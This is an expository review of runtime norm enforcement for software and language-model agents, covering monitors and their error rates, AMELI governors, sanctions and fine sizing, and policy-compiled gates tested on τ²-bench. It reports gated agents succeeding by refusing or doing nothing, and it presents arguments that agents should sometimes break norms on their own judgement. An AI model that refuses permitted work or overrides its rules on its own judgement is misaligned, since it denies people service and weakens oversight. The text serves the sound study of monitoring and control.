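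A system can also have one central monitor or many local ones. A central monitor is simpler because all the evidence is in one place, but if that monitor fails, nothing is monitored. Testerink (2017), in *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement*, adds that rules on sensitive data may forbid anyone to collect all the evidence in one place. For example, hospitals in several countries might not be allowed to pool their patients' files. Each could run its own monitor and pass on only what it may share, such as the time of a compatibility check. But exchanging messages takes time, so local monitors may detect a violation later than a central one would.

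Observers that are themselves agents may have reasons not to report what they see. Monitoring takes effort, and the survey warns that it may conflict with their own goals. For example, a hospital that depends on an allocator for its next kidney may hesitate to report that allocator.

### Error rates of working monitors

The survey also found that most designs treated the monitor as an abstract component and that monitors were seldom built. Researchers on language-model agents have since built several and measured their mistakes. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that use "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools with written rules attached. One of its rules has the same form as the compatibility norm: if a file requires validation, an agent must validate that same file before another step uses it. In one run, an agent estimated a camera's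 motion and used the unchecked estimate to locate moving objects in a driving video, validating only the final output. Each step looked correct on its own, so a checker that judged the steps one at a time would have missed the violation.

On 152 labelled runs, the monitor caught 69 of the 72 that contained violations and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 harmless ones. It receives only the agent's tool calls, so it misses whatever happens inside a script. About nine in ten of its alarms were real, but only because nearly half the runs contained violations. If 10 in 1,000 runs contained violations, the same error rates would give about 10 real alarms and 99 false ones. Violations may be much more common than that, since Li and colleagues confirmed 34 among 216 runs of published skills. At that frequency, nearly two-thirds of alarms would be real.

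Other monitors have raised more false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks in recorded runs but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless ones. Stopping the agent at every alarm would interrupt that legitimate work.

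## Choosing between preventing a breach and responding to it

An alarm signals that an agent is breaking a norm or is about to, but the institution still has to decide what to do. According to Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, every operational reading of a norm has the system either constrain agents so that the unwanted behaviour cannot occur, or detect violations and react to them. If the system prevents violations, an allocator's attempt to assign an unchecked kidney has no effect. If it reacts to them instead, the assignment goes through, and the institution then has to deal with both the allocator and the kidney.

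On one account, preventing a breach requires full control over the agent that the norm binds, so the choice between prevention and response depends on whether that control exists. Many prohibitions can be enforced with less. An organ exchange, for example, does not control an allocator program that somebody else wrote, but it can block a prohibited assignment if assignments take effect only when the exchange's own software records them.

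### Governors in AMELI

AMELI, the platform that runs institutions written in ISLANDER, works on this principle. As Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, describe it, an outside agent never communicates directly with other agents. The institution gives each agent a governor, a program of its own through which all the agent's messages must pass. Each running scene also has a scene manager, which keeps track of the state of the conversation. A message takes the following route:

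1. The agent asks its governor to send a message in a scene.
2. The governor replies that the request is correct, incorrect or not understood, and forwards a correct one to the scene manager.
3. The scene manager looks for an arrow that leaves the current state and carries a matching label, and tests any constraints attached to that arrow.
4. If the message passes, the scene moves to its next state and the governors of the addressees deliver the message.
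5. If it fails, nobody receives it, the scene stays where it was, and the governor reports the failure to its agent.

In one run of a market, a buyer called BIGWire tried to submit a demand for 0 units at 18 euros. A constraint in the specification ruled this out, so the demand never reached the other traders.

A designer could build the compatibility norm into such a graph by drawing the arrow for `assign` only from states that follow a completed compatibility check. The scene keeps the values from earlier messages, so a constraint on the arrow can require the assignment to involve the same organ and recipient as the check. This prevents an assignment before the check, the case that complicated the violation condition in the organ record.

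ISLANDER also has rules that create obligations, such as the duty to pay after winning an auction. The governor adds an obligation to its agent's list when the triggering messages occur and removes it when the agent sends the messages that fulfil it. The agent can ask to see the list. But the platform has no operation for an obligation that the agent fails to fulfil, so an unpaid debt stays on the list.

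### What the design could not express

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues started from ISLANDER and noted that its norms could not include prohibitions, permissions, sanctions, temporal operators such as "before", or any action except sending a message.

ISLANDER has no explicit prohibitions and forbids a message by leaving out an arrow, so a reader can't tell whether the law forbids the message or the designer forgot it. A lawyer checking the institution against the regulation therefore has no written prohibitions to compare. A scene can contain a time-out, which moves the conversation on if nobody sends a valid message, but a norm cannot require that a heart be assigned within six hours of its extraction. Governors also cannot stop a surgeon from transplanting a kidney that nobody has assigned, because the surgeon sends no message.

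Aldewereld and colleagues also objected that institutions built from constraints alone severely limit their agents' autonomy. Their extension adds an interpreter for violation rules to the governors, so that the platform can record a breach and an enforcer can respond to it. A violation rule can refer only to messages that appear on an arrow of the protocol, so the designer has to make a forbidden message possible, by adding an arrow for it, before the institution can punish its use.

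### The case for letting agents break norms

Aldewereld (2007), in *Autonomy vs. Conformity*, compared the two approaches for police intelligence, where agents decide whether to share privacy-sensitive information. An institution can restrict agents to procedures known to comply with the law, or it can monitor them and punish violations. Aldewereld prefers monitoring because fixed procedures severely reduce the agents' autonomy. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues add the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi's argument that a violation can sometimes serve the system as a whole.

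*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such violations. A driverless taxi exceeds the speed limit because its passenger is having a medical emergency. A robot guide dog, which must obey its user, is told to cross on a green light but moves the other way because a car is running the red light. A system that made speeding or disobedience impossible would have harmed the people it was meant to protect.

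The exceptions could be written into the norm, but Slavkovik and colleagues argue that nobody can list constraints for every situation outside small, controlled environments. That seems right for city traffic. The argument has less force for an organ exchange with a few dozen kinds of message, which is fairly close to a small, controlled environment.

They also argue that violations carry information, and that an institution should respond to them according to the agent's reasons:

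- An agent that breaks a norm because it expects to escape notice, or finds the sanction worth paying, receives the sanction.
- An agent with a good justification, like the taxi with the sick passenger, has its sanction waived.
- An agent that breaks a norm openly in order to change it receives the sanction, but the institution also logs the case as a sign that the norm may need reform.
- A "troll", which breaks norms to show that it can, receives the sanction and has no influence on reform.

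Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a social network that bans users for posting images of female nipples. Activists post them anyway in open protest, because the rule also applies to videos about checking for breast cancer. If the network blocked every such image before it appeared, other users would see neither the image nor the ban. The operator could log the blocked attempts and still learn that people object, but the protest would no longer be public. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that digital systems make it tempting to replace norms with constraints, and that this can violate people's basic rights. This is a stronger argument against such constraints than one based on the autonomy of software, since a program that allocates organs has no obvious interest in being able to allocate them unlawfully.

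### Criteria for the choice

The reasons to prevent a breach rather than respond to it are that some harm cannot be undone and sanctions would not deter some violators. For example, fining the allocator does not help a patient who has already received an incompatible kidney, and expelling an agent has little effect if its owner can register it again under a new name.

These considerations and the arguments for response lead to five questions to ask about a norm. Most of the questions have different answers for the organ rule than for a buyer's duty to pay on time.

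| Question | Assigning an unchecked organ | Paying late |
|---|---|---|
| Does the breach pass through a point the institution controls? | Yes, the exchange records every assignment | No, the breach is a payment that does not arrive |
| Can the system judge it at that moment? | Yes, by looking for an earlier check | Yes, once the deadline has passed |
| Can anybody undo the harm? | Only until the operation | Usually, by paying later with interest |
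| Would a sanction influence the violator? | Perhaps, but it would not help the patient | Usually, if the buyer wants to keep trading |
| Could a breach be justified? | Rarely | Sometimes, for instance if the goods were faulty |

Prevention is the better choice for the organ rule. There are two consistent ways to write the organ record, and the institution should use the one about attempts, so that the exchange rejects any assignment that starts without a completed check.

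The exchange also needs a way to allow the rare breach that is justified. Suppose a patient will die within hours and the laboratory has lost power. The exchange could let a named doctor override the refusal, provided the reason is recorded and the decision is reviewed afterwards. It would then prevent breaches by the allocator but respond to breaches by the doctor, who can give reasons and answer for the decision.

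An exchange has to respond to late payment rather than prevent it, because it cannot send the buyer's money. But it can withhold something the buyer wants until the buyer pays. For example, an auction house can rule that nobody may collect an item before paying for it, and a gate can enforce that rule completely. The rule does not guarantee payment, but it ensures that the seller still has the item if the buyer disappears.

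### Why refusing actions is not enough

A gate checks each proposed action against the norms and allows or blocks it. An agent breaks an obligation by failing to act, so the gate has no action to block. For example, a protocol that allows a buyer to send only `pay` can't get a payment from a buyer whose program has stopped responding.

When an agent fails to perform a required action, the institution can sometimes perform it instead. In a Dutch auction, the auctioneer starts with a high price and lowers it until somebody accepts. *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) considers an auctioneer that fails to announce the next lower price in time. The norm then authorises the system to announce the price and lower the auctioneer's public reputation, and the auctioneer has to pay a fine. The auction can continue without the auctioneer's cooperation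 because the system can calculate the right price from a formula. If an allocator fails to assign a heart, the exchange can take over only if it has the data and authority to choose a recipient.

Even a much more powerful gate has limits. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, studied guards that may use a complete model of everything the system could do. In their definitions, a run is an infinite sequence of states, and a norm picks out the runs that comply with it. A guard G takes the history so far and returns the states that the system may enter next. It is free of deadlock if it always leaves at least one state open after any history it has allowed. Write R for the runs that remain possible under a deadlock-free guard and N for the runs that comply with the norm, and suppose that compliance is possible. Then

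`G enforces the norm if R is not empty and R ⊆ N`

`G enforces the norm perfectly if R = N`

Perfect enforcement thus rules out every violation and nothing else.

Their example of a norm without a perfect guard has two states. In terms of organ allocation, a heart is waiting in state W, and the allocator has assigned it in state A. The system can stay in W or move to A, but it can't leave A. The norm is that the allocator must assign the heart eventually, with no deadline.

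One possible guard always returns only A. It enforces the norm but never lets the allocator wait, although waiting for a while is lawful. Another guard allows both A and W for as long as the heart is waiting. It permits every lawful run, but also the endless run W, W, W, ..., which breaks the norm.

No guard can do better than these two in both respects. To permit every lawful run, a guard must let the allocator wait one more step however long it has already waited, so it also permits waiting forever. Unlimited computing power does not help, because no finite period of waiting is itself a violation. Alechina and colleagues prove that norms of this kind can in general be enforced imperfectly. For example, a guard could require an assignment after the hundredth step, but this adds a deadline that the norm does not contain.

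Norms that forbid something or set a deadline do not have this problem. A violation of such a norm is complete at a definite moment, and Alechina and colleagues prove that a guard can enforce these "safety" norms perfectly if it can look enough steps ahead. A guard that looks too few steps ahead can let the system into a dead end. In one of their examples, the system has two routes. The first leads unavoidably to a forbidden state after three steps, and the second never reaches one. A guard that looks two steps ahead allows the first route and then has no permitted state left to return, while one that looks three steps ahead blocks that route at the start. For many safety norms, the designer can remove the need to look far ahead by computing in advance every state from which a violation is inevitable. The guard then only has to check whether the next state is on that list.

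By this theorem, the six-hour rule for hearts has a perfect guard, which allows waiting until the last possible moment and then returns only A. This guard can rule out inaction because the model assumes that the system always moves to one of the states the guard allows. A real gate cannot force the allocator to choose a recipient before the six hours run out. An AMELI governor, for example, can only block messages.

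### Complying by stopping

An agent, or a gate acting on its behalf, can also avoid a violation by halting. In *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015) call an agent weakly compliant if every step it takes satisfies the norms, not counting the point where it stops because no lawful step is left. A strongly compliant agent satisfies the norms at every point of an infinite run, so it never has to stop for this reason.

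Their example is a robot in a care home. The family requires it to leave the patient's room immediately when they come in, and the physician requires it to hold a device immediately on request. The family comes in just as the physician asks it to hold the device. If the robot stops, it is weakly compliant, but it has neither left the room nor held the device, so to the people in the room it has broken both norms.

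Van Riemsdijk and colleagues distinguish stopping from waiting. In their model, `wait` is an action that leaves the world unchanged while duties move forward in time. An agent that may not act now but must act at the next step can wait and then do its duty. The model inserts `stop` only when every step, including waiting, would break a norm. They prove that any agent can comply strongly if its norms only ever forbid actions, because it can always wait. Norms that oblige the agent to act also allow strong compliance, but only if the agent can perform the required action whenever the duty applies and two such duties never apply at once. The robot's duties fail the second condition.

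The same difference matters for the organ exchange. With the compatibility norm alone, a gate can refuse an assignment without causing a breach, since the allocator can wait for the laboratory. But if the six-hour rule also applies and the test is still running when the last minute begins, that rule requires the allocator to assign the heart while the compatibility norm forbids it. Refusing the assignment then prevents a breach of the compatibility norm but guarantees a breach of the six-hour rule. Refusing is probably still right, because an incompatible heart could kill the recipient, but the designer has to decide this in advance. The designer should also plan what happens to the heart, perhaps by having it offered to another patient whose test is complete.

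A designer who counts only forbidden actions will miss this cost, since an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. (Later sections report how refusals affect the work of language-model agents.)

### Separating sanctions from repairs

The institution needs plans for handling violations when prevention fails or when the designer has chosen to respond to them rather than prevent them. In the organ record, the sanction (the report to the board) applies to the allocator, while the repairs apply to the state of the system.

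One way to distinguish repair from punishment is to ask what would still need doing if the allocator's owner shut it down for good right after the breach. Punishing the allocator would then achieve little, except perhaps as a warning to others, but somebody would still have to stop the kidney. By this test, the incident log entry, which the record lists among the repairs, is a borderline case because it helps with the recovery and also provides evidence for the board.

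Fornara and Colombetti use "sanction" more broadly and list four purposes: to deter agents, to compensate those they have harmed, to protect the system from further harm, and to return it to an acceptable state. One measure rarely serves all four. In the example of the unchecked kidney, a fine may deter agents, a payment compensates the patient, and suspending the allocator protects other patients, but only withdrawing the assignment returns the system to an acceptable state.

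Responses to a violation differ in who carries them out. Some are owed by the violator, such as paying a fine within an hour. These create a new obligation, which the violator can also break, so the institution has to monitor it. If the violator acts in time, the violation counts as extinguished, and otherwise as irrecoverable. Others are left to an enforcer, who is authorised but not obliged to take them, such as lowering the violator's reputation or expelling it. Whether the enforcer acts has no effect on the status of the violation, because the violator is not responsible for an enforcer's neglect. A designer who wants certain violations to bring a definite punishment can assign it to the system itself, which applies it automatically.

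### How large a fine has to be

Suppose an allocator gains 100 by skipping a compatibility check, and random inspections catch 5% of such breaches. If F is the fine, the allocator's average profit from a breach is

`100 − 0.05 × F`

This is negative only if F is greater than 2,000. The fine must be more than twenty times the gain because the allocator pays it only once in twenty breaches. At the same detection rate, the 50-credit fine for smoking in the example by Aldewereld and colleagues would deter only agents that gain less than 2.5 credits from a cigarette.

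The figure of 2,000 depends on several assumptions, and changing them can move it a long way.

- The allocator keeps its gain when the institution catches it. If the institution takes the 100 back, the fine has to exceed only 1,900.
- The allocator can pay. If it has only 500 in its account, no fine can cost it more, and the institution would have to catch more than 20% of breaches.
- The allocator knows the chance of detection. If it believes that the chance is 1%, it will expect to profit from a breach unless the fine exceeds 10,000.
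- The monitor never accuses an innocent allocator. If it wrongly flags 1% of lawful assignments, complying costs money too, and the fine must exceed 100 / (0.05 − 0.01) = 2,500. Honest allocators then lose an average of 25 per assignment.
- The allocator cares only about its average profit. One that dislikes risk needs less of a threat, and one that expects to be shut down next week may need more.

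The calculation also assumes that the agent makes such calculations, or at least behaves as if it did. Fornara and Colombetti state that sanctions deter agents that can reason about them. Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe such agents, which weigh their goals, norms and sanctions before choosing a plan and may accept a sanction to achieve a goal. An agent like that would skip the check if the fine were 1,900 and run it if the fine were 2,100.

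Many software agents do not change their behaviour in response to fines. An allocator with a fixed program and a bug in it will skip the check however high the fine is. Raising the fine can still work if the owner has to pay it, because the owner can repair the program, but only after noticing the fines and finding the bug. The trolls that Slavkovik and colleagues describe are harder still to deter, because they want the sanction and a higher fine makes their point more impressive.

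It is harder to tell whether penalties will deter language-model agents. In the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, severe collusion fell sharply once an institution announced and applied sanctions, so such agents can respond to penalties. But those agents played firms whose purpose was profit, and penalties directly reduced that profit. A customer-service agent trying to complete a refund has no account of its own, and a fine on its operator may never appear in the text it works from. Even if the fine does appear, the model may not give it the weight that the formula assumes. Suspending the agent's access protects the institution whether or not the threat of suspension affects the agent's behavior.

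## Compiling written policies for language-model agents and testing the result

A gate blocks forbidden actions whether or not a language model responds to penalties, but it can only apply rules that a program can evaluate. Companies write their policies in prose, often hundreds of lines on bookings, refunds and payments. Turning these into rules by hand is slow, so since 2025 several groups have used language models to translate them. Judging the quality of the resulting rules is harder than producing them.

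### A simulated service desk

Much of this work uses the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, whose tasks are set at an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test talks to it and calls the company's tools. Some tools only read data, and a call to a tool that changes data is a "write". According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), a task requires the agent either to refuse a request that breaks the company's written policy or to make a particular change. At the end, the benchmark compares the database with the correct final state and checks whether any statements the task specifies about the conversation are true. A common score is pass^k, the estimated chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed.

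The airline's tools leave compliance almost entirely to the agent. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline's policy document warns twice that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules. If the agent cancels a ticket when the policy forbids it, the cancellation goes through. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that in 78% of a small model's failures on the airline tasks, the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error. The retailer's tools check more preconditions themselves, so a gate adds less there.

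### From clauses to rules

NOMOS, the compiler that Yu and colleagues built, turns a policy into a gate in four passes:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each came from.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It may only complete the phrase "block when ...", with a condition from a fixed list. It does this five times, because its answers vary from run to run.
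3. A program checks every candidate against the list of tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects the defective ones. It merges duplicates and drops candidates that too few of the five runs produced.
4. The program writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it, and a report of every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a language model. In an earlier version, the model could phrase rules freely, and some rules were reversed, blocking the case that the policy permitted. The fixed phrase removed that error, but a person must first write the list of conditions, 34 for the three companies, and the code that evaluates each one.

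A finished rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a tool while its condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks a tool until its condition holds. If the fact that a condition depends on is missing, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition stops it. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for anything that needs consent or authorisation. The compatibility norm for organs would become a precondition on `assign`, so an allocator could not assign an organ without a recorded compatibility check.

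The gate accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If the agent writes "the customer has confirmed", the gate ignores it, because the agent's conduct is what is being checked. In an organ exchange, a result from the laboratory's system would count as evidence of a compatibility check, but the allocator's own claim to have done one would not. The institution must still trust the tools, and a tool that returns free text instead of labelled fields gives the gate much less usable evidence.

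A customer's "yes" also covers only one write. In one recorded conversation, a customer confirmed a booking, the first attempt failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again. The gate blocked the retry because the failed attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent blamed a system restriction and transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the rule by pointing out, fairly, that a retry may differ from what the customer approved.

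### Rules that can never work

The retailer's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start by looking up their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. From this clause, the language model extracted a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. But the lookups are tools too, so when a customer gives an email address and the agent calls `find_user_id_by_email`, the rule blocks the call because the customer is not yet authenticated. The agent has no other way to authenticate the customer, so no conversation could get past this step.

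NOMOS detects this with a table that lists the tools that can satisfy each condition. If a rule blocks one of those tools, the program removes that tool from the rule. The repaired rule blocks ten other tools until one of the lookups has succeeded, as intended.

The other checks are about as simple. The table gives the outcomes for the two companies in the main evaluation.

| Candidate rules | Airline | Retail |
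|---|---|---|
| Extracted in five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for a tool that only reads | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| All structural defects | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |
| Found in too few of the five runs | 3 | 1 |
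| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules in the gate | 10 | 5 |

Repaired candidates stay in the pool, so some appear in two rows. Most of the fall from 79 to 10 and from 53 to 5 comes from merging, since the same sound rule can turn up in all five runs. But the defects are still serious. When Yu and colleagues drew a fresh set of candidates and compiled it with all the checks switched off, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function.

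A stronger extractor made some of the same mistakes. When Yu and colleagues used a leading commercial model, six of its 91 candidate rules for the airline read an argument that the tool did not have. Another required authentication and would have refused every call, because the airline has no authentication tool.

The checks test each rule separately, so they can miss conflicts between rules. Suppose an exchange's first rule requires the patient's file before a laboratory test, and its second requires the test before anyone opens the file. Neither rule blocks the tool that satisfies it, so both pass, but neither step can come first and the exchange can't proceed. Yu and colleagues confirm that such a pair loads without an error or warning. Finding the conflict requires something closer to the search through whole dialogues that Esteva and colleagues used for electronic institutions.

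### Replaying old conversations

A rule can also work and pass every structural check yet contradict the policy it came from. For example, the telecoms policy contains the instruction "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send them.

Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task. They counted how often each rule would have refused a call to each tool. The telecoms rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests, and about half of the successful conversations contained such a request. The same rule also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The right repair was therefore to remove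 the rule from the payment-request tool and keep it on the tool that restores lines.

Replay takes little compute because the conversations already exist and the gate needs no language model. But it can't show what a live agent would do after a refusal, since the recorded agent continues as if the call had not been refused. A successful run can also contain calls that broke the policy without changing the final result. Yu and colleagues therefore flag only pairs of rule and tool with a refusal rate of at least 90%.

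This threshold missed at least one mistake, because no airline rule had reached 90%. The airline's policy says "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and the compiled rule blocks all use of the tool that updates a reservation's flights for basic economy tickets. But changing cabin on the same flights, which the policy allows, also requires that tool. An audit of refusals found four that wrongly blocked such a change. Comparing the compiled rules with a hand-written set could not have revealed the mistake either, because the people who wrote that set had misread the clause in the same way. Neither replay nor structural checks can settle whether a change of cabin counts as modifying a flight, because that depends on the meaning of the term.

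### Fewer violations, and fewer actions

Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer, so that they could measure the gate's effect without relying on the gate's own rules. They used the separate set to check every write carried out by an agent based on the 26-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| | Writes | Violations | Share | Share if one "yes" covers several announced writes |
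|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline, gate | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail, gate | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 5.3% |

The fall in violations is large on either reading of the confirmation clause. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involve two clauses for which the compiler never produced a rule. One concerns where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. A gate cannot enforce a clause that is missing from it, and its behaviour does not reveal the omission.

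The hand-written checker had also missed those two clauses. Yu and colleagues discovered this when they used another language model to judge 160 of the writes. Its verdicts matched the checker's only about half the time. Of the 77 disagreements over the encoded clauses, 30 were factual errors by the model, 43 were differences of interpretation, mostly about confirmation, and three were real violations that the checker had missed. After they added the two missing rules, the retail figure with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

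Fewer violations could also mean that the agent did less work. At the retailer, the number of writes hardly changed. At the airline, the guarded agent made only a third as many writes as the unguarded one, yet it completed more tasks. Its success rate on single attempts rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be due to chance. The rate at which it succeeded in all three of three attempts rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, which probably isn't due to chance. Retail success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference well within random variation.

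Some of this success comes from conversations in which the agent changes nothing, as the airline result for a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, shows. With the gate, the model's writes fell from 413 to 28 over 250 conversations, while its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. At most 28 of the 117 successful conversations can have contained a write, so the agent succeeded without one in at least 89. The airline tasks suit a gate well because they include many requests that an agent should turn down. At a real airline whose customers mostly ask for permitted changes, a gate would help less and wrongful refusals would do more harm.

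### Does the translation match the policy?

FORGE, the system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, puts more of the effort into this question. It expresses policies in Datalog, a logic language originally made for querying databases. In that style, the compatibility norm would be

`Deny(a) :- Assign(a, o, r), not Checked(o, r).`

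or, in words, refuse action a if it assigns organ o to recipient r and there is no record of a finished check on that pair. FORGE also keeps a graph of which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. A rule can therefore require that an approval belongs to the same session as the action it approves, even when several agents are at work.

A language model can write these rules from a policy, and the rules can then be checked for coverage and faithfulness. Coverage means that every relevant requirement in the policy has at least one rule. Faithfulness means that the text a rule is meant to encode justifies the rule. A coverage check should have exposed the retail clauses that NOMOS left out, and a faithfulness check is meant to catch errors like the reversed telecoms rule. Neither check proves that the translation is correct, and Palumbo and colleagues state that it carries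 no formal guarantee.

They do guarantee that an action never executes if the Datalog policy denies it, but only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts supplied to the monitor are accurate. The second condition is hard to meet in customer service, because some of their airline rules depend on the reason a customer gives for cancelling, which a program has to work out from the conversation. If the program misreads the reason, the monitor will apply a correct rule to a false fact.

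On τ²-bench, FORGE raised average success for three leading models from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained the most on the airline tasks, rising from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Yu and colleagues report that an earlier version raised success from 58% to 98%, but on six selected tasks.

Other groups generate ordinary program code instead of rules. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) compile a policy into a separate guard for each tool before the agent goes into service. According to Yu and colleagues, the system rewrites each guard until it passes tests based on a language model's examples of compliance and violation. A separate suite of 61 hand-written tests then scores the result. The generated tests will catch a guard that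 crashes or omits a condition. They are less likely to catch a misreading such as the one about basic economy tickets, because the same misreading could affect both the guard and the examples.

*VeriGuard* (2025) proves that the generated code satisfies a set of formal constraints. A proof covers every possible input, which no list of tests can do. But language models write both the constraints and the code from the same description, so the proof can establish only that the two agree. The system also uses a language model at run time to extract the verified function's inputs from the agent's data, and the proof does not cover that step.

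*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates policies into Cedar, a language for access rules from Amazon Web Services. Two critics check the translation. One is an ordinary program that looks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. The other is a language model that compares the rules with the original text. Cedar evaluates each request on its own and keeps no history, so a norm that depends on an earlier event, like the compatibility rule, needs other software to store that event and pass it to Cedar.

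Mondl and colleagues also replayed recorded runs, taken from a benchmark of medical-record tasks. Other researchers had written an 88-rule policy for the benchmark and hand-coded guards for 23 of the rules. Among 300 runs with those guards in place, 86 tried to change a record, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of them. Mondl and colleagues take the high figure as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy. They may be right, but a rule set that no agent could satisfy would produce much the same number, and they measured coverage, not whether an agent could still do its work. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, would treat so many refusals in successful runs as a warning.

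The best protection against a shared misreading is probably to have a person approve the intended meaning before anybody generates a policy. *AutoCedar* (2026) works this way, and keeps the approved target fixed while a language model repairs its draft. On 200 cases with a known correct answer, 89.0% of its policies were equivalent to that answer, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. (For LEANGUARD, people reviewed and corrected the drafted rules themselves.)

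Some clauses can't be written as code, and a few systems give those to a second language model. *Think Before You Act* (2026) turns the airline's policy into 86 questions for a reviewer to answer before a write goes ahead, such as whether the customer meets at least one of the grounds for cancellation. Yu and colleagues built a similar verifier, modelled on PolicyGuard, which reads the whole conversation before each write. With it, the agent completed about as many tasks as with their compiled rules, but conversations took 74% longer on average. When they switched the verifier to a locally run model, it did clearly worse than the compiled rules.

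### When one action requires another

Most of the rules so far block an action. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) covers rules that require the agent to follow one action with another. In its system, which is for a voice assistant in a car, a language model compiles the policy at the start of the first conversation that uses it. Under one clause, when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close every window that is more than 20% open. The compiled rule specifies the tool that reads the window positions, the 20% threshold, and the call that closes a window.

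Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, and the two rear windows are 0% and 10% open. The assistant drafts a single action, turning on the air conditioning. The system simulates the car's resulting state, finds two windows above the threshold, and returns the draft with the two missing calls written out. The assistant adds them, and the system simulates the new draft and finds nothing missing. If the draft had also opened all four windows to 50%, the system would have detected that in the simulation and asked the assistant to close them all.

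This partly addresses the problem that a gate cannot make an agent act. The system can hold back an action the agent proposes until the agent adds what the policy requires. It is less strict than a gate, however, because in the published procedure a draft that still fails after the last permitted round is revised once more and then sent without another check.

The benefit was modest. The assistant succeeded in all three attempts on 16 of the 30 hidden tasks, compared with 15 for the organisers' baseline, and at least once on 24, compared with 20. It used more than four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the baseline and took 19.2 seconds per turn instead of 3.2. It did worst on ambiguous requests. Code can check that the assistant asked a question and received a "yes" but, as Bouchekir and colleagues note, not whether it should have asked.

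### A study that found no effect

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reported that gates did not significantly reduce forbidden writes on τ²-bench. The study tested two OpenAI models as agents in 2,160 conversations on 90 airline and retail tasks, under four levels of control ranging from no gate to a gate that could end the conversation.

Im's main subject was how to tell a good conversation from a bad one. Companies typically have a language model judge the transcript, because they lack the correct answers that a benchmark has for every task. When run twice, Im's judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations, but it agreed with the benchmark's own score on only 56.2%. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a write that the policy prohibited. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document in its instructions.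 A much stronger model passed six of them without the policy. Given the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the two people had found entirely correct.

A very simple check, which compares whether the task called for a write with whether one took place, also caught all 11. It misses writes with the wrong content, and somebody has to specify in advance which requests call for a write. Policy compliance was hard for the people to judge too. They agreed on it in only 65% of cases at first, and in 74% after discussing the criterion.

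Im used the simple check to measure the gates. The table lists the airline results alongside those of the other two studies. The figures for Im's gated runs are calculated from the published counts of runs that changed.

| | What decides | Agent | Measure | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | compiled rules | Gemma 26B | writes that break a clause | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Reddy and colleagues | four hand-written rules | GPT-4o mini | tasks completed | 29.6% | 42.0% |
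| Im | a language model | GPT-4.1 mini | runs with a write when none was due | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Im | a language model | GPT-4.1 | runs with a write when none was due | 18.0% | 18.0% |

The choice of agent does not seem to explain the difference. Without a gate, GPT-4.1 mini scored 36% on the airline tasks in a trial run, close to the 39.2% scored by Yu and colleagues' agent, so it had as much room to improve. Reddy and colleagues also saw a gain with the much stronger GPT-5.2, from 61.2% to 71.6%, although they ran this experiment only once, unlike the one with GPT-4o mini.

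The tasks explain the retail results fairly well. Im found a forbidden write in only 0.8% of unguarded retail conversations, so a gate had almost nothing to prevent, and Reddy and colleagues also saw little benefit in retail. The tasks explain the airline results less well, because all three studies used 50 airline tasks, and Im ran the same version of the benchmark as Yu and colleagues.

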